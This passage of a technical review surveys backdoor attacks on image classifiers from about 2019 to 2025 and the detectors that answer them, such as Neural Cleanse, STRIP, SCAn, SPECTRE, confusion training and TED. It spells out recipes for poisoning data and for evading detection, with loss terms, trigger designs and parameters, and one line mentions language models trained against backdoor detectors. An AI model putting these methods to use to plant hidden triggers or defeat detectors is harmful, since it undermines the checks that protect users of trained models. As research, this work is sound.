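Cheng, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Deep Feature Space Trojan Attack of Neural Networks by Controlled Detoxification*, found that a complicated trigger is not enough to hide a backdoor. They used a style as the trigger, with a generator network redrawing each image as if it had been taken at sunset. The model learned to react to a simple purplish tint instead. ABS, a scanner from 2019, could find this shortcut by raising the activation of individual neurons, checking whether this changed the model's answers, and using the suspicious neurons to reconstruct a trigger.

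Their remedy, "controlled detoxification", has no explicit $D$. It trains shortcuts away one at a time:

1. The attacker trains the model on the poisoned data and finds the neurons that react most strongly to the trigger.
2. A second generator learns to add simple features, such as a tint, that activate those neurons and cause the wrong answer.
3. The attacker gives the resulting images their correct labels and retrains the model on them, so that the simple feature alone no longer works.
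4. The attacker repeats the process until the second generator can no longer find a simple feature.

ABS detected five of nine models before detoxification and none afterward. The four it initially missed included all three models for faces and ImageNet, a collection of larger photographs, so the style trigger alone was enough to evade ABS there. Neural Cleanse gave all nine detoxified models an anomaly index below its threshold of 2, though the highest was 1.92. Cheng and colleagues also tried a detector that learns from examples of clean and backdoored models. It missed all three models they gave it, but its 500 backdoored training examples did not include this kind of attack. They thought producing enough detoxified models to train it properly would take too many resources.

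Pang, Ji and colleagues (2019), in *A Tale of Evil Twins*, went after two detectors at once. They started from TrojanNN, an earlier attack that designs a trigger and then retrains the model to respond to it. In their version, the attacker alternates between improving the trigger for the current model and improving the model for the current trigger:

$$\min_{\theta,\,r,\,m}\; L_{\text{backdoor}} + \lambda\,|m| - \nu H$$

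The attacker chooses the model weights $\theta$, the trigger pattern $r$ and its mask $m$. Here $|m|$ is the mask size from Neural Cleanse, $H$ is STRIP's entropy score for triggered images, and $\nu$ is a second weighting coefficient. The minus sign rewards high entropy, which makes triggered images look clean to STRIP. The mask term is puzzling because it favors small masks, which Neural Cleanse flags.

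The attack still evaded both detectors more often than TrojanNN did. On traffic signs, with a trigger 40% as wide as the image, it lowered the anomaly index by more than 2. It also lowered STRIP's F1 score, which combines misses and false alarms in a number from 0 to 1, by more than 0.3. However, Pang and colleagues ran STRIP with 8 blends per image instead of the usual 100, so their version was noisier than the original. In a separate test on CIFAR-10, they added ABS's cost function to the loss, and ABS's detection rate fell from nearly 100% to 40%.

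### What the attacker pays

These attackers lost little clean accuracy or ASR. In the standard setting with one target class, Doan and colleagues measured an ASR at most one percentage point below LIRA's. The largest loss of clean accuracy that Cheng and colleagues reported was 2.5 points, on face recognition, and came from the initial poisoning. Accuracy and ASR fluctuated only slightly in the six models they tracked through detoxification.

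Computing time was a larger burden, but the attacker spends it only once. Tan and Shokri needed 30 passes through the data to defeat the two filters and 1,000 to defeat pruning. Cheng and colleagues spent about five hours training the sunset generator on one graphics card, then up to two and a half hours on detoxification.

Some attackers also had to accept a more noticeable trigger. Pang and colleagues evaded ABS best with large triggers, which gave them more room to optimize. The sunset style looked natural, but restyling the images reduced the accuracy of clean CIFAR-10 models from more than 91% to between 55% and 61%.

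Avoiding one detector can expose the attacker to another. Pang and colleagues showed this in an experiment that targeted individual images instead of using a shared trigger. The more the attacker altered the image, the less they had to alter the model. On a 20-class part of ImageNet, increasing the change to the image reduced the detection rate of a test for altered models from 63% to 44%, but raised the rates of two tests for altered images from about 16% to about 50%.

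Pang and colleagues had little success combining detectors. They stamped the trigger reconstructed by Neural Cleanse onto clean images, then used those as the images that STRIP blends with each input. The combination improved the F1 score against their own attack by less than 0.2, and it did worse than plain STRIP against the original TrojanNN. An attacker who expects a combined detector can also add its signal to the training loss.

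Pruning and fine-tuning defenses did better. In 2025, Xu and colleagues tested the sunset attack of Cheng and colleagues on a CIFAR-10 model, where it had an ASR of 100%. Fine-tuning on clean data equal to 1% of the training set reduced the ASR to 2% and left clean accuracy at 95%. Of the eight other pruning and fine-tuning methods, seven brought the ASR below 23%, while Fine-Pruning left it at 94%. Detoxification had removed the simple features that ABS looks for, but the backdoor still depended on a few neurons that responded strongly to the trigger. Xu and colleagues designed an attack called Grond to avoid this weakness by pruning such neurons throughout training.

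### Attackers who cannot change the training

An attacker who can only poison the training data cannot directly use any of these attacks, because the victim chooses the loss. Qi and colleagues made this point about the attacks of Tan and Shokri, Doan, Cheng and Zhong, which in their view left open whether poisoned data alone could defeat the filters. Tran and colleagues' argument therefore still held for people who train their own models.

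Detoxification comes closest to working without control of the training process, because it adds correctly labeled images to the training set. An attacker could make such images with their own network and add them to a public dataset. Cheng and colleagues did not test whether the images would have the same effect on a model the attacker had not trained.

The line also depends on the victim's software being trustworthy. An attacker who tampers with the training code can add the extra term to the victim's loss. This is the idea behind later "blind backdoors". By 2026, researchers were also training language models against backdoor detectors in the same way.

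## 2020 to 2022: Triggers that are invisible, split up or different for each input

An attacker can also evade a detector by choosing a different kind of trigger. Most early defenses, including Neural Cleanse and STRIP, were designed for a single, usually small pattern that works on every image. Even Fine-Pruning may depend on a fixed pattern. *Invisible Backdoor Attack with Sample-Specific Triggers* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2020) suggests that backdoor neurons are separate from ordinary ones because a network needs only a few neurons to recognize such a simple pattern.

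From 2020, researchers designed triggers that were invisible, split up or different for each input. Defenders responded by searching for a trigger's effect inside the model instead of its appearance in the image.

### One trigger per image

*Dynamic Backdoor Attacks Against Machine Learning Models* (2020) had already varied the trigger. One version drew patterns at random from a preset distribution, and another trained a generator network together with the target model to find better ones. But the trigger still did not depend on the image it was added to.

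Nguyen and Tran (2020), in *Input-Aware Dynamic Backdoor Attack*, tied each trigger to one image. (This is a different Tran from the one behind Spectral Signatures.) Their attacker controls training and trains a generator $g$ alongside the classifier. The generator takes an image $x$ and returns a pattern $g(x)$, which the attacker pastes onto $x$ through a mask. Without further constraints, the generator settles on one pattern for every image, which is an ordinary backdoor. Nguyen and Tran therefore added a diversity loss, which compares two images $x$ and $x'$:

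$$L_{\text{div}} = \frac{\|x - x'\|}{\|g(x) - g(x')\|}$$

If two images are 10 units apart and their patterns are 5 apart, the loss is 2. If the patterns are only 0.1 apart, the loss is 100, so training pushes the patterns apart.

Even with a different pattern for each image, the classifier could learn to react to every pattern on any image. To prevent this, the attacker also trains it on mismatched pairs, in which image $x$ has the pattern made for $x'$ but keeps its correct label. The table shows how the trained models performed, including on mismatched pairs made from test images.

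| Dataset | Clean accuracy | ASR | Accuracy with another image's trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 99.5% | 99.5% | 95.3% |
| CIFAR-10 | 94.7% | 99.3% | 88.2% |
| Traffic signs | 99.3% | 99.8% | 96.8% |

The attack needs both the mismatched pairs and the diversity loss. When Nguyen and Tran left out the mismatched pairs on CIFAR-10, clean accuracy and ASR stayed the same, but a trigger made for one image now worked on others. Neural Cleanse gave that model an anomaly index of 9.43, far above its threshold. When they left out only the diversity loss, the generator produced the same pattern for every image. The classifier then had to give identical inputs two different labels, and its accuracy stayed at 10%.

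The complete attack passed Neural Cleanse on all three datasets, since no small patch works on every image. It also evaded STRIP, because STRIP's blending changes the image so the trigger no longer matches it. However, the attacker has to compute a new trigger for every input and can't just put a sticker on a road sign. The trigger patterns were also easy to see, and Nguyen and Tran called them unnatural.

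Li and colleagues designed an attack, ISSBA, that creates a different trigger for each image and only requires the attacker to alter training data. It uses steganography, the practice of hiding messages in other material. An encoder network learns to hide a short string in an image while changing the image's appearance as little as possible, and a decoder network, trained with it, tries to read the string back. The attacker then uses the encoder to hide the same string, such as the name of the target class, in some training images and gives them the target label. The encoder fits its changes to each image, so the added noise differs between images even though the string is the same. The victim's network learns to associate the string with the target label through ordinary training.

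With 10% of the training images poisoned, the ASR was 99.5% on a 200-class subset of ImageNet and 100% on a face-recognition dataset with 100 people. Clean accuracy fell by less than one percentage point on both. Poisoning 2% of the images was enough for an ASR above 95%. An encoder trained on one of the datasets also worked on the other, so an attacker can reuse it.

Li and colleagues checked whether the triggers were specific to their images by adding the noise made for one image to another. The ASR fell to 23.3% on ImageNet but was still 98.1% on faces, perhaps because faces resemble each other. The face model therefore had a nearly universal trigger, yet Neural Cleanse could not reconstruct it. The trigger's size is a likely explanation. ISSBA's noise covers the whole image, while the two older attacks in the comparison used a small square in one corner, which Neural Cleanse did reconstruct.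 Because the comparison changed the trigger's size as well as its variety, it cannot show that variety alone defeats the defense.

Varying the trigger's pixels also did not keep the poisoned examples apart from each other inside the model. When Qi and colleagues tested the SPECTRE filter, it removed nearly all the poisoned examples of both ISSBA and the input-aware attack.

### Triggers that people overlook

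Most earlier triggers add something to the image, such as a patch, a faint picture or a reflection. In *WaNet*, Nguyen and Tran (2021) argued that people are good at noticing foreign content but poor at noticing slight changes of shape. Their trigger bends the whole image slightly, as if it were printed on a rubber sheet and pulled in several places.

The attacker creates the warp once, as a field $M$ that gives every pixel a small offset:

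$$M = \phi\big(\uparrow(\psi(R) \cdot s)\big)$$

$R$ is a coarse grid of random offsets, 4 by 4 in the main experiments. The function $\psi$ divides them by their average size, and $s$ sets the strength of the warp. The arrow stands for smooth interpolation from the grid to every pixel, and $\phi$ cuts off offsets that would reach past the edge of the image. Each pixel of the triggered image takes its color from the position that $M$ points to. WaNet uses the same $M$ for all images, so its trigger is fixed, but no patch can reproduce it.

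Training on warped images with the target label gave a high ASR, but Neural Cleanse detected the model. The patch it reconstructed was a small set of scattered points, because the network had learned the tiny pixel-level traces that warping leaves behind rather than the warp itself. Nguyen and Tran fixed this by adding training images with other, randomly altered warps and their correct labels. Those images contain similar traces, so the traces no longer predict the target class and the network has to recognize the particular warp $M$. On CIFAR-10, the resulting model had a clean accuracy of 94.2% and an ASR of 99.6%, and it classified 93.6% of randomly warped images correctly. Its anomaly index was lower than that of a clean model.

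Several attacks add near misses with correct labels in this way. The input-aware attack uses mismatched pairs, and Cheng and colleagues used images with simple tints for detoxification. Without these examples, the backdoored model would respond to more inputs than the attacker intended, including some that are easier for a defender to find.

To test whether people notice the warp, Nguyen and Tran explained each attack to 40 participants and asked them to judge whether 50 traffic-sign images, half of which had the trigger, were genuine. The participants were wrong about 28% of the images in the WaNet test and at most 7.7% in the tests of four older attacks. They accepted 38.6% of the warped signs as genuine, while random guessing would give 50%. People who knew what to look for could therefore sometimes spot WaNet's trigger, for example because some round signs were no longer quite round.

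An attacker cannot make a trigger arbitrarily faint. *Invisible Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks via Steganography and Regularization* (2019) found that a shorter hidden text is harder to see but also harder for the network to learn. Zhong and colleagues warn that a very slight trigger hardly implants a backdoor. In WaNet, the attack success rate (ASR) dropped when the warp was too weak, because the network treated the few poisoned images as ordinary images with wrong labels.

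### Triggers in several parts

In federated learning, many participants train one model without sharing their data. In each round, a server sends the current model to some of them, they train it on their own data, and the server averages their changes. *DBA* (Xie, Huang and colleagues, 2020) splits a trigger among several malicious participants. For images, the trigger was four small bars, and each of four malicious participants added only one bar to their training images. The attacker uses all four bars at test time, although the complete trigger never appears in anyone's training data.

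On handwritten digits, the ASR was still 89% after 50 rounds, compared with 21% for a single attacker who used the complete trigger. Xie and colleagues concluded that splitting the trigger makes a backdoor stronger, longer-lasting and harder to detect. Many later attacks built on this idea.

But the comparison also changed the number of attackers from one to four. Lian, Zeng and Wang (2026), in *Splitting the Trigger or Adding Attackers?*, reviewed 19 studies of distributed backdoors and found none that compared a split trigger with the complete trigger used by the same attackers. They ran this comparison in 875 training runs. Adding attackers who all used the complete trigger raised the ASR in every configuration, by 7.5 to 83.4 percentage points on average. Splitting the trigger among the same attackers changed the ASR by −16.5 to +18.5 points when both versions were tuned equally.

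They also recreated one of the original CIFAR-10 experiments. After 100 rounds without poisoning, the split trigger's ASR was 8.5 points higher than a single attacker's who struck once, in line with the original result. But with four attackers using the complete trigger, the ASR was 22.8 points higher than the single attacker's. Most of DBA's reported advantage therefore came from having more attackers.

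Lian and colleagues found that splitting a trigger changes what the model learns. The best single piece reached a median of 86% of the complete trigger's ASR in models trained on separate pieces, compared with 19% in models trained on the complete trigger. No model needed all four pieces. A split attack thus creates several partly working triggers, and a defense that disables the complete pattern might leave one of the pieces active. However, when they repaired models with Neural Cleanse, it suppressed the pieces too.

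The position of the pieces mattered more for that repair. With the bars in the four corners of CIFAR-10 images, the split trigger still had an ASR of 58.4% after Neural Cleanse, compared with 35.4% for the complete trigger in the same positions. Xie and colleagues had found the corner layout ineffective, so how well it works seems to depend on the training setup. Their attackers each submitted a single amplified update, while those in the newer test sent ordinary updates over many rounds.

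A composite trigger is meant to work only when two features occur together. *Composite Backdoor Attack for Deep Neural Network by Mixing Existing Benign Features* (Lin, Xu and colleagues, 2020) builds such triggers from features the model already recognizes. For instance, a model might label an image "bird" whenever it contains both an airplane and a car. The model also learns the correct labels for airplanes and cars from ordinary training images that show them separately, so neither object sets off the backdoor alone.

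Lin and colleagues tested the attack on seven tasks. The backdoored models were about as accurate as the original models on ordinary inputs, and neither of two backdoor scanners detected any of the backdoors. A scanner that looks for a small foreign pattern is poorly suited to this trigger, which consists of whole, familiar objects. The combination of objects can still reveal the attack. *The "Beatrix" Resurrections* (2022) introduced a detector that flagged the target class of a composite backdoor using Gram matrices, which record how strongly pairs of features are active at the same time.

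### Searching for the trigger inside the model

Neural Cleanse searches for a mask and pattern, which cannot represent a warp or a trigger that changes with each image. But very different changes to an image can have a similar effect on its latent representation, so later inversion methods search for triggers in latent space.

Let $R(x)$ be the latent representation of image $x$ and $c$ the layers that turn it into a label. In the notation used for Neural Cleanse, the basic idea is to find a mask $m$ and a pattern $\Delta$ for which

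$$c\big((1-m)\cdot R(x) + m\cdot\Delta\big) = t$$

for nearly every clean image $x$, where $t$ is the suspected target class. The mask now selects entries in the representation instead of pixels. The search must also find a change to the image that produces this inner change, because an attacker who uses the finished model can supply only images.

In 2022, Wang, Mei and colleagues introduced FeatureRE, which moved inversion from pixels to features. It relies on the fact that triggered images tend to form a separate group inside the model. Unicorn adds a transformation function so that the search can also cover triggers in other spaces, such as changes to the numerical precision of an image's colors. BTI-DBF trains a generator to change the features that the backdoor uses while preserving those for the normal task. It also avoids the slow class-by-class search.

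Xu and colleagues classify the methods by the attacks they are meant to handle:

| Method | Where it searches | Triggers that vary between images | A different target for each class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neural Cleanse | Pixels | No | No |
| FeatureRE | Latent representations | Yes | No |
| Unicorn | Several spaces | Yes | No |
| BTI-DBF | Latent representations | Yes | Yes |

All four need clean data and access to the model's weights. "Yes" means that the method's assumptions allow for such an attack, but the method may still miss it.

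### Why hiding from the eye can expose a trigger elsewhere

Xu and colleagues observe that invisible triggers can stand out more inside the model than the visible triggers of BadNets and Blend. They suspect that an attack that changes the pixels less must rely on more influential features to succeed.

A short calculation makes this plausible. In many classifiers, the last layer gives each class $k$ a score by multiplying the representation by a list of weights $w_k$ and adding a constant. Suppose the true class $y$ leads the target class $t$ by a score of $G$ on a clean image $x$. The triggered image $x'$ gets the label $t$ only if the trigger overcomes that lead, which requires

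$$\|R(x') - R(x)\| > \frac{G}{\|w_t - w_y\|}$$

The right-hand side does not depend on how visible the trigger is. If the lead is 8 and the weights of the two classes are 2 apart, the representation has to move by more than 4. If a patch changes the image by 10 units, the network has to move the representation by more than 0.4 for each of those units. If a faint warp changes the image by only 1 unit, the network has to amplify the change ten times as much.

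A defender can look for unusual amplification directly. CLP, a pruning method, does this without any data and removes the parts of a network whose output can change sharply when their input changes slightly.

The calculation does not prove that triggered images must form their own cluster. The trigger has to move an image's representation away from where it was, but an attacker who controls training can move it to where ordinary images of the target class lie, as Tan and Shokri did. WaNet and ISSBA focus on how the image looks and do not train the model to prevent this separation.

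Spectral Signatures failed to detect WaNet, but the attack may still leave a trace in a model's representations. Nguyen and Tran ran the filter on 5,000 clean and 1,172 warped CIFAR-10 images, and the scores of the two groups overlapped completely. They suggested that WaNet has no small set of dominant backdoor neurons to produce a signature. Xu and colleagues, however, describe WaNet as clearly separable in latent representations, and they found prominent backdoor neurons in attacks with hidden triggers. Both results on separation can be right, because Spectral Signatures examines a single direction, and two groups that overlap along it may be far apart along another.

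A trigger can also leave traces that people do not see. Zhong and colleagues cite work which found that triggered images from various attacks look abnormal in the frequency domain. This form describes an image by how quickly its brightness and color vary from place to place. A defender can make the traces easier to detect by converting images to it.

The patch attack that Qi and colleagues designed against data filters keeps poisoned images from forming a separate cluster inside the model, but a person who inspects the images can see the patches. Xu and colleagues tested 12 attacks against 17 defenses and found that attacks that hid the trigger in the image or in the latent representations were still vulnerable to defenses that examine the model's weights.

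## 2021 to 2025: Poisoned data that hides among clean data inside the model

Spectral Signatures and Activation Clustering assume that poisoned and clean examples form separate clusters in a model's latent representations, a property called latent separability. Attackers who controlled training could already merge the clusters, but it was unclear whether poisoned data alone could do so. By 2021, two more sensitive filters, SCAn and SPECTRE, could find clusters that the older filters missed. An attack published in 2022 evaded both using only poisoned data, and defenders began to look for other signals.

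### TaCT and SCAn

Tang, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Demon in the Variant*, first studied why the clusters form. They poisoned a set of German traffic signs with 200 triggered images (0.5% of the training data), all from one class. The backdoor worked on more than half of all signs, although most of them belonged to classes the attacker had not used. When they put the trigger on random pictures that belonged to no class, the model assigned at least 98.7% of them to the target class. The trigger determined the model's output almost by itself, so triggered images had similar representations whatever else they showed.

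Their attack, TaCT, makes the backdoor depend on the rest of the image as well as the trigger. It creates a source-specific backdoor in the same way as the attack that defeated STRIP, using correctly labeled "cover" images that also have the trigger. With 2% attack images and 1% cover images, the backdoor worked on 98.0% of triggered images from the source class and 4.7% of those from other classes. The network had to combine the trigger with features of the source class, and the poisoned images' representations mixed with those of clean images.

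This defeated Activation Clustering. When set to catch 95% of poisoned classes, the defense flagged no clean classes with ordinary backdoors, but it flagged 77.5% of them with TaCT.

Tang and colleagues designed SCAn to catch TaCT by comparing each class with all the others. It treats the representation of an image in class $t$ as a sum of two parts:

$$r = \mu_t + \varepsilon$$

In face recognition, $\mu_t$ represents the person and $\varepsilon$ the pose, lighting and expression. SCAn assumes $\varepsilon$ has the same distribution in every class, because a smile changes most faces in similar ways. A poisoned class should then have two centers, one for its real members and one for the images the attacker moved there.

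SCAn uses clean data to estimate $S_\varepsilon$, the covariance matrix of $\varepsilon$, which describes how far images of the same class normally spread in each direction. It then splits every class into two groups and measures how much better two centers fit the data than one:

$$J_t = \sum_{r}\Big[(r-\mu_t)^\top S_\varepsilon^{-1}(r-\mu_t) - (r-\mu_{j})^\top S_\varepsilon^{-1}(r-\mu_{j})\Big]$$

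Here $\mu_j$ is the center of the group that contains $r$. The matrix $S_\varepsilon^{-1}$ gives more weight to directions in which all classes vary less. K-means, which Activation Clustering uses, weights all directions equally, so it can miss a small gap in a direction with little variation. SCAn flags classes whose $J_t$ is far above the median.

On traffic signs poisoned with TaCT, SCAn caught 95% of the poisoned classes with a false alarm rate of 0.15%. It needed few clean images, in one test only 0.3% of the size of the dataset. It still worked when 17% of the supposedly clean images were poisoned.

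Tang and colleagues also attacked SCAn. They adjusted the trigger step by step, each time poisoning the data, training a new model and running SCAn to see whether the score had fallen. After 10,000 steps, which took a month on two graphics cards, they had made no meaningful progress. They also found that $S_\varepsilon$ varied widely between models trained on the same data from different random starting points, so an attacker could not easily predict its value in the victim's model. They had searched only for a better trigger pattern, but the attack that later defeated SCAn changed how the attacker distributes triggers and labels across the poisoned images, and did not require an estimate of $S_\varepsilon$.

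### SPECTRE

*SPECTRE* (Hayase, Kong and colleagues, 2021) addressed a weakness in Spectral Signatures, a filter by Tran and colleagues. The filter looks for outliers along the direction in which a class varies most, but the poisoned images may stand out in a different direction.

Suppose the clean images in a class have a standard deviation of 10 along one direction and 1 along another. Poisoned images make up 5% of the class and lie 5 units away along the second direction, but otherwise spread out in the same way. The variance is 100 along the first direction and about

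$$1 + 0.05 \times 0.95 \times 5^2 \approx 2.2$$

along the second. Spectral Signatures would choose the first direction, where the poisoned images are hidden in the middle of the clean ones.

SPECTRE first rescales the representations so that clean images have the same spread in every direction, a step known as whitening:

$$\tilde h = \hat\Sigma^{-1/2}(h - \hat\mu)$$

Here $h$ is an image's representation, and $\hat\mu$ and $\hat\Sigma$ are estimates of the clean images' mean and covariance. In the example, the variance is now 1 along the first direction and still 2.2 along the second, so the second direction stands out.

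The defender has no separate set of clean images, so SPECTRE must estimate $\hat\mu$ and $\hat\Sigma$ from the poisoned data. It uses robust statistics, methods that remain accurate when a small share of the data is corrupted. An ordinary covariance estimate would include the stretch that the poisoned images cause, and whitening would then remove the signal the filter needs. *Towards a Defense Against Federated Backdoor Attacks Under Continuous Training* (2022) describes a case in which whitening with an ordinary estimate makes the direction chosen by the filter essentially random. In the same case, the filter without whitening would remove only clean images, which increases the share of poison.

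Each image then gets an outlier score:

$$\tau = \frac{\tilde h^\top Q\,\tilde h}{\mathrm{Tr}(Q)}, \qquad Q = \exp\!\left(\frac{\alpha(\tilde\Sigma - I)}{\|\tilde\Sigma\| - 1}\right)$$

$\tilde\Sigma$ is the covariance of the whitened data, and $Q$ gives more weight to directions in which the data are still stretched. All directions count equally when $\alpha$ is 0, and only the most stretched direction counts when $\alpha$ is infinite. Hayase and colleagues set $\alpha$ to 4, which lets the filter find poison spread over several directions. In one test with 500 poisoned images, using only the most stretched direction left 118 of them in the data, while $\alpha = 4$ left none.

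The robust estimator's mathematical guarantee assumes that clean representations follow a normal distribution and that there are many more images than a CIFAR-10 class contains. Each representation in these experiments had 4,096 numbers, and each class had only 5,000 clean images. SPECTRE therefore keeps only the most important directions before making the estimate. The filter's performance depends heavily on how many directions it keeps, and keeping 60 could make it fail completely.

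When the trigger was a single pixel, Spectral Signatures failed against attacks with between 64 and 256 poisoned images, but SPECTRE removed the backdoor at every number of poisoned images tested. SPECTRE also worked against attacks that put one of several pixels on each training image and all of those pixels on the test images. In the conference version of the SPECTRE paper, Hayase and colleagues wrote that it can remove backdoors completely "whenever the benchmark backdoor attacks are successful".

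Tests by Qi and colleagues supported this claim for existing attacks and gave the strongest evidence yet for latent separability. SPECTRE caught nearly all the poison from six of these attacks, including TaCT, and discarded only 0.2% of the clean images.

### Adaptive-Blend and Adaptive-Patch

Qi and colleagues considered two possible reasons why the clusters form. A backdoored model may learn such a strong signal for the trigger that it overwhelms everything else in the representation. The model may also learn the backdoor as a shortcut unrelated to its ordinary task, so it need not represent triggered frogs and real airplanes alike.

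Their attack tries to prevent both. The attacker adds a trigger to images from all classes, but changes only some of the labels. A random share of these images keep their correct labels and are called regularization samples. This share, $\eta$, is the "conservatism ratio". The rest get the target label and are called payload samples. A model that always predicts the target label when it detects the trigger will get the regularization samples wrong. To fit both kinds of samples, the model has to use the rest of the image as well, so its representation of a poisoned image becomes a mixture of the trigger and the image's ordinary features.

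TaCT's cover images have a similar effect, but they let the model learn a simple rule based on the source class. Qi and colleagues choose the regularization samples at random from all classes, so the model has no simple rule to learn.

Regularization samples also weaken the backdoor, because they teach the model that the trigger often doesn't change the label. To compensate, the attacker uses weak, partial triggers in the training data and saves the full trigger for the attack. The partial triggers also vary between images, which helps keep the poisoned images from forming a tight cluster.

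The version called Adaptive-Blend uses a faint picture of Hello Kitty as its trigger. On CIFAR-10, it works as follows:

1. The attacker selects 300 of the 50,000 training images. With $\eta = 0.5$, 150 become payload samples and 150 become regularization samples.
2. The attacker divides the trigger picture into a grid of 16 pieces and adds a random half of them to each selected image. There are 12,870 ways to choose 8 pieces out of 16, so few of the images have the same partial trigger.
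3. The pieces have an opacity of 0.15 in the training images, so each affected pixel is 15% trigger and 85% original image.
4. After the victim has trained the model, the attacker adds all 16 pieces to a new image with an opacity of 0.2.

Multiplying the number of pieces by their opacity gives a rough measure of trigger strength, which is 1.2 in training and 3.2 in the attack. When the training trigger is ambiguous to the model, the model can still respond to the attack trigger because it is more than twice as strong.

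Adaptive-Patch uses four small patches instead of a picture. The attacker adds one partly transparent patch to each poisoned training image and two opaque patches to the test image. Patches usually produce a clearer cluster than blended pictures, so this version uses $\eta = 2/3$, with 300 regularization samples for 150 payload samples.

Qi and colleagues measured separation with the silhouette score. An image's score is $(b-a)/\max(a,b)$, where $a$ is its average distance to images in its own group and $b$ is its average distance to images in the other group. An average score near 1 means the groups are far apart, and one near 0 means they overlap. The table shows these scores and the results for SPECTRE, averaged over three runs.

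| Attack | ASR before defense | Payload samples removed by SPECTRE | ASR after retraining | Silhouette score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *BadNets* patch | 99.9% | 100% | 0.8% | 0.47 |
| TaCT | 96.5% | 100% | 1.7% | 0.29 |
| Blend | 89.0% | 96.4% | 5.7% | 0.26 |
| Adaptive-Blend | 76.5% | 6.9% | 69.0% | 0.11 |
| Adaptive-Patch | 97.5% | 0.0% | 94.8% | 0.09 |

SPECTRE removed about 225 images from the target class. Removing that many at random would have caught roughly 4% of the payload samples, so SPECTRE did little better than chance against Adaptive-Blend and worse than chance against Adaptive-Patch. SCAn and Activation Clustering removed none of the payload samples from either attack, and Spectral Signatures removed 13.3% and 10.0%. The test favored the defenses because Qi and colleagues trained models with and without data augmentation (random flips and crops of the training images) and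 reported whichever result was better for the defense.

The attack needs both of its main ideas. Without regularization samples, SPECTRE caught 67.3% of Adaptive-Blend's payload samples, and the ASR after retraining was 9.1%. With regularization samples but the same full trigger in training and testing, the ASR was only 52.1% before the defense and 32.5% after it. Regularization also helped an older attack that uses several single pixels as triggers. SPECTRE reduced the original version's ASR from 87.7% to 2.4%, but only from 73.8% to 62.5% after Qi and colleagues added regularization samples.

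### Limits of the attack

Adaptive-Blend has a lower ASR than ordinary Blend, and adding more regularization samples widened the gap. With 450 of them, SPECTRE detected none of the poisoned samples, but the ASR was only 56.5%.

The attack also needs the right number of payload samples. When Qi and colleagues reduced the number from 150 to 100, Adaptive-Blend's ASR fell to 58.2%, and with 50 it was 18.1%. With about 1,000, the trigger became so common that the model learned a strong signal for it despite the regularization, and the attack became much easier to detect. An attacker who does not know how much of the poisoned data a victim will use could easily end up with too many or too few payload samples.

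Qi and colleagues also used labels showing which images were poisoned to find the best straight boundary between poisoned and clean images, and could still see that the two groups had different distributions. A real defender does not have those labels, but the result means a better detector might still find a signal. Qi and colleagues left open whether poisoned data alone could remove the difference completely.

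The results on other datasets and networks are harder to interpret. On German traffic signs, SPECTRE removed none of the payload samples from either adaptive attack, but it also removed none from ordinary Blend or TaCT, so its failure there is not evidence for the adaptive design. On the same dataset, Spectral Signatures caught 74.4% of Adaptive-Patch's payload samples but also discarded a quarter of the clean images.

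The CIFAR-10 results came from ResNet-20, which has only 270,000 parameters. In *Towards A Proactive ML Approach for Detecting Backdoor Poison Samples*, Qi, Xie and colleagues (2022) repeated the test with ResNet-18, which has 11.2 million. SPECTRE caught 90.2% of the poison from Adaptive-Blend and 77.8% from Adaptive-Patch, and retraining brought the ASR below 4% for both. They found Adaptive-Blend's poisoned images much easier to separate in the larger network. However, SPECTRE also discarded 2.0% of the clean images, up from 0.5% in the earlier test, so a larger deletion budget may explain part of the improvement. Network size alone cannot explain it, because SPECTRE had caught no poison from either attack on VGG-16 or MobileNet-V2.

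### Confusion training

The paper with the ResNet-18 results, which shares several authors with the attack paper, also proposes a new defense. Earlier filters train a model on the suspect data in the usual way and rely on the backdoor leaving a visible trace, which an attacker can plan for. But once the attacker has handed over the data, the defender controls everything after that and can train a model solely to expose the poison.

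Confusion training does this by preventing the model from learning its ordinary task. The defender needs a small set of clean images, 2,000 in the main experiments. At every training step, the defender gives some of these images random wrong labels and combines them with a batch of suspect data. The loss is

$$\frac{\ell(\text{suspect batch}) + (\lambda-1)\,\ell(\text{mislabeled clean batch})}{\lambda}$$

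where $\lambda$ is large enough for the mislabeled images to dominate. The suspect data may teach the model that a picture of a frog is a frog, but the mislabeled images keep contradicting this. Nothing contradicts the link between the trigger and the target class, because the clean images do not contain the trigger. By the end, the model gets most clean images wrong but still gives poisoned images the attacker's label. The defender removes the training images whose labels the model predicts correctly and trains a new model on the rest.

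The wrong labels change at every step so that the model can't memorize them. The defender also repeats the process several times, each time dropping the images the model fits worst. These are mostly clean, so the share of poison in the remaining data rises and the backdoor becomes easier to detect.

On CIFAR-10, confusion training caught 96.2% of the poison from Adaptive-Blend and 96.0% from Adaptive-Patch, with false alarm rates of 3.5% and 2.8%. Retraining then reduced the ASR to 2.2% and 1.4%. On traffic signs, where SPECTRE had again caught nothing from either attack, confusion training caught 98.3% and 94.2%. In all, Qi and colleagues tested the method against eleven attacks on CIFAR-10, and it brought the ASR below 5% for each one.

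The filter is less precise with fewer clean images. With 250, it still caught 92.7% and 84.3% of the poisoned data from the two attacks, but it also discarded about a fifth of the clean training data. Confusion training worked reliably with ResNet-18 and MobileNet-V2 but often failed with VGG-16 and DenseNet-121, which Qi and colleagues attribute to those networks being harder to train. This is less of a problem because a defender can use one network to clean the data and another for the final model.

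### TED and TED-LaST

Topological Evolution Dynamics (TED), a detector from 2024, checks inputs while the model is in use. It tracks how an input's representation changes from layer to layer, so it doesn't need poisoned and clean inputs to form separate clusters in the last layer. Its inventors introduced an improved version in *TED-LaST* (Mo, Cheng and colleagues, 2025).

Suppose the model labels an input "airplane". At each layer, TED ranks a set of clean reference images by their distance from the input and records the position of the nearest airplane. If the input really is an airplane, another airplane is usually at or near the top of the list throughout. If it is a frog with a trigger, the early layers may place it among other frogs, with the nearest airplane in, say, 40th place. The airplane moves to the top only in later layers, as the trigger takes effect. The ranks from all $N$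 layers form a list,

$$\mathrm{TED}(x) = [K_1(x), K_2(x), \dots, K_N(x)]$$

and an outlier detector trained on clean inputs flags unusual lists.

TED had been effective against attacks that use correctly labeled triggered images, but it did worse when attacks combined these with partial triggers. On CIFAR-10, its F1 score was 69.4% against Adaptive-Blend and 79.3% against Adaptive-Patch. Mo and colleagues found two reasons. The outlier detector learned what was normal from all classes together, so a triggered input could pass by resembling a clean input from any class. TED also gave every layer equal weight, although some layers distinguish triggered inputs from clean ones much more clearly than others.

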